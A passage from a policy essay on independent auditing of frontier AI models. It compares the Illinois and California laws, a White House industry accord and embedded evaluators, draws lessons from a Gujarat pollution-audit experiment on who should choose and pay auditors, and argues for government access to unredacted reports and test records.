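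The two states' laws would work better together if Illinois accepted only auditors that California had approved. Illinois would then not need to set up its own approval system. A developer would still choose among those auditors and could favour the one reputed to be the most lenient.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Kalkar and colleagues regard the accord as self-regulation and warn that it could devalue independent verification. Their objection is reasonable, though public commitments by six large companies could also create the steady demand for auditors that the field lacks.

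Earlier that month Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to "embed" outside evaluators, who would work inside the companies with nearly the same access as employees. This addresses the biggest practical weakness of outside testing, because embedded evaluators can see models before release, talk to the engineers and notice problems that no questionnaire would reveal. Anthropic has since partnered with the consultancy Accenture to build an evaluation practice.

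Like the FAA's delegated units, embedded evaluators depend on the company for access and may grow close to its staff. But the government has less authority over them, because their duties come from an agreement with the developer, whereas Boeing's representatives had a legal duty to the FAA. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing findings have already begun.

| Arrangement | Must a developer take part? | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | What does the government receive? |
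|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, if large enough | Developer | Developer | A redacted report |
| California SB 813 | No | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer may pay | Reports on auditors' methods and funding |
| White House accord | No | Developer | Developer | No enforceable right to the results |
| Embedded evaluators | No | Developer | Depends on the agreement | Whatever the agreement allows |

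In all four, the developer chooses. By contrast, the European Commission can appoint the experts who evaluate a model on its behalf.

### Does it matter who chooses and pays?

The best evidence comes from a field experiment, cited by Stein and colleagues, on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. Under the normal system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit even though the true levels were often higher.

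For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then cut pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

AI audits are harder to check than pollution audits. A technician can measure smoke from a chimney again the next day, but two competent teams can get different results from the same AI model. There are also few qualified AI auditors, so assigning them at random could send a biology specialist to a cybersecurity test. Still, AI auditors have the same incentive to please a paying customer, and it is probably stronger when there are only a few customers.

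Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar system for AI. Developers would have to pay fees into a common fund, and an independent administrator would choose and pay an approved evaluator for each job. The fees have American precedents. Drug companies have helped fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992, and public companies pay for the board that oversees their financial auditors. Two of the people behind the proposal lead or work for organizations that evaluate AI, so a compulsory fund could bring their field more business. But the Gujarat results support the proposal's central idea.

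Delay is the main practical problem. Stein and colleagues warn that public appointment can slow testing, and testers already have little time before a release. The administrator could reduce the delay by approving evaluators for each kind of risk in advance and assigning them before the model is ready.

### What the government must still be able to check

Even a well-chosen auditor can make mistakes, so officials need to see more than a certificate. In Illinois, the developer must send the auditor's report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 30 days, but it may first remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security or public safety. It can make the same redactions if officials ask for access to the report.

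Another part of the law exempts unredacted reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so lawmakers evidently expected the state to hold some. Yet the audit provisions do not require developers to hand over unredacted reports. The details developers are allowed to remove, such as how someone got around a safeguard, could be the ones officials most need.

Even a full report is only the auditor's account of the evidence, so the government also needs the test records and a right to repeat some tests on the same version of the model. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that an oversight body review some audits chosen at random, along with high-risk cases and audits that have drawn credible complaints. Random selection matters because auditors who know which cases officials will examine can be careful only with those.

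The auditor should also be free to report that the evidence was insufficient. Illinois lets developers restrict note-taking and make auditors read documents on company premises. These rules sensibly protect a secret model design, but they can make a long technical record hard to check. An auditor who could not see enough to reach a conclusion should say so in the report, and the government should be able to demand the missing material.

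Illinois could fix the gap in its law by requiring developers to give the full report to a few named officials, under the state's existing confidentiality rules. Those officials would need someone who could understand the report. A state emergency agency is unlikely to have its own frontier-model testers, so it might have to borrow people from CAISI or share a small team with other states.
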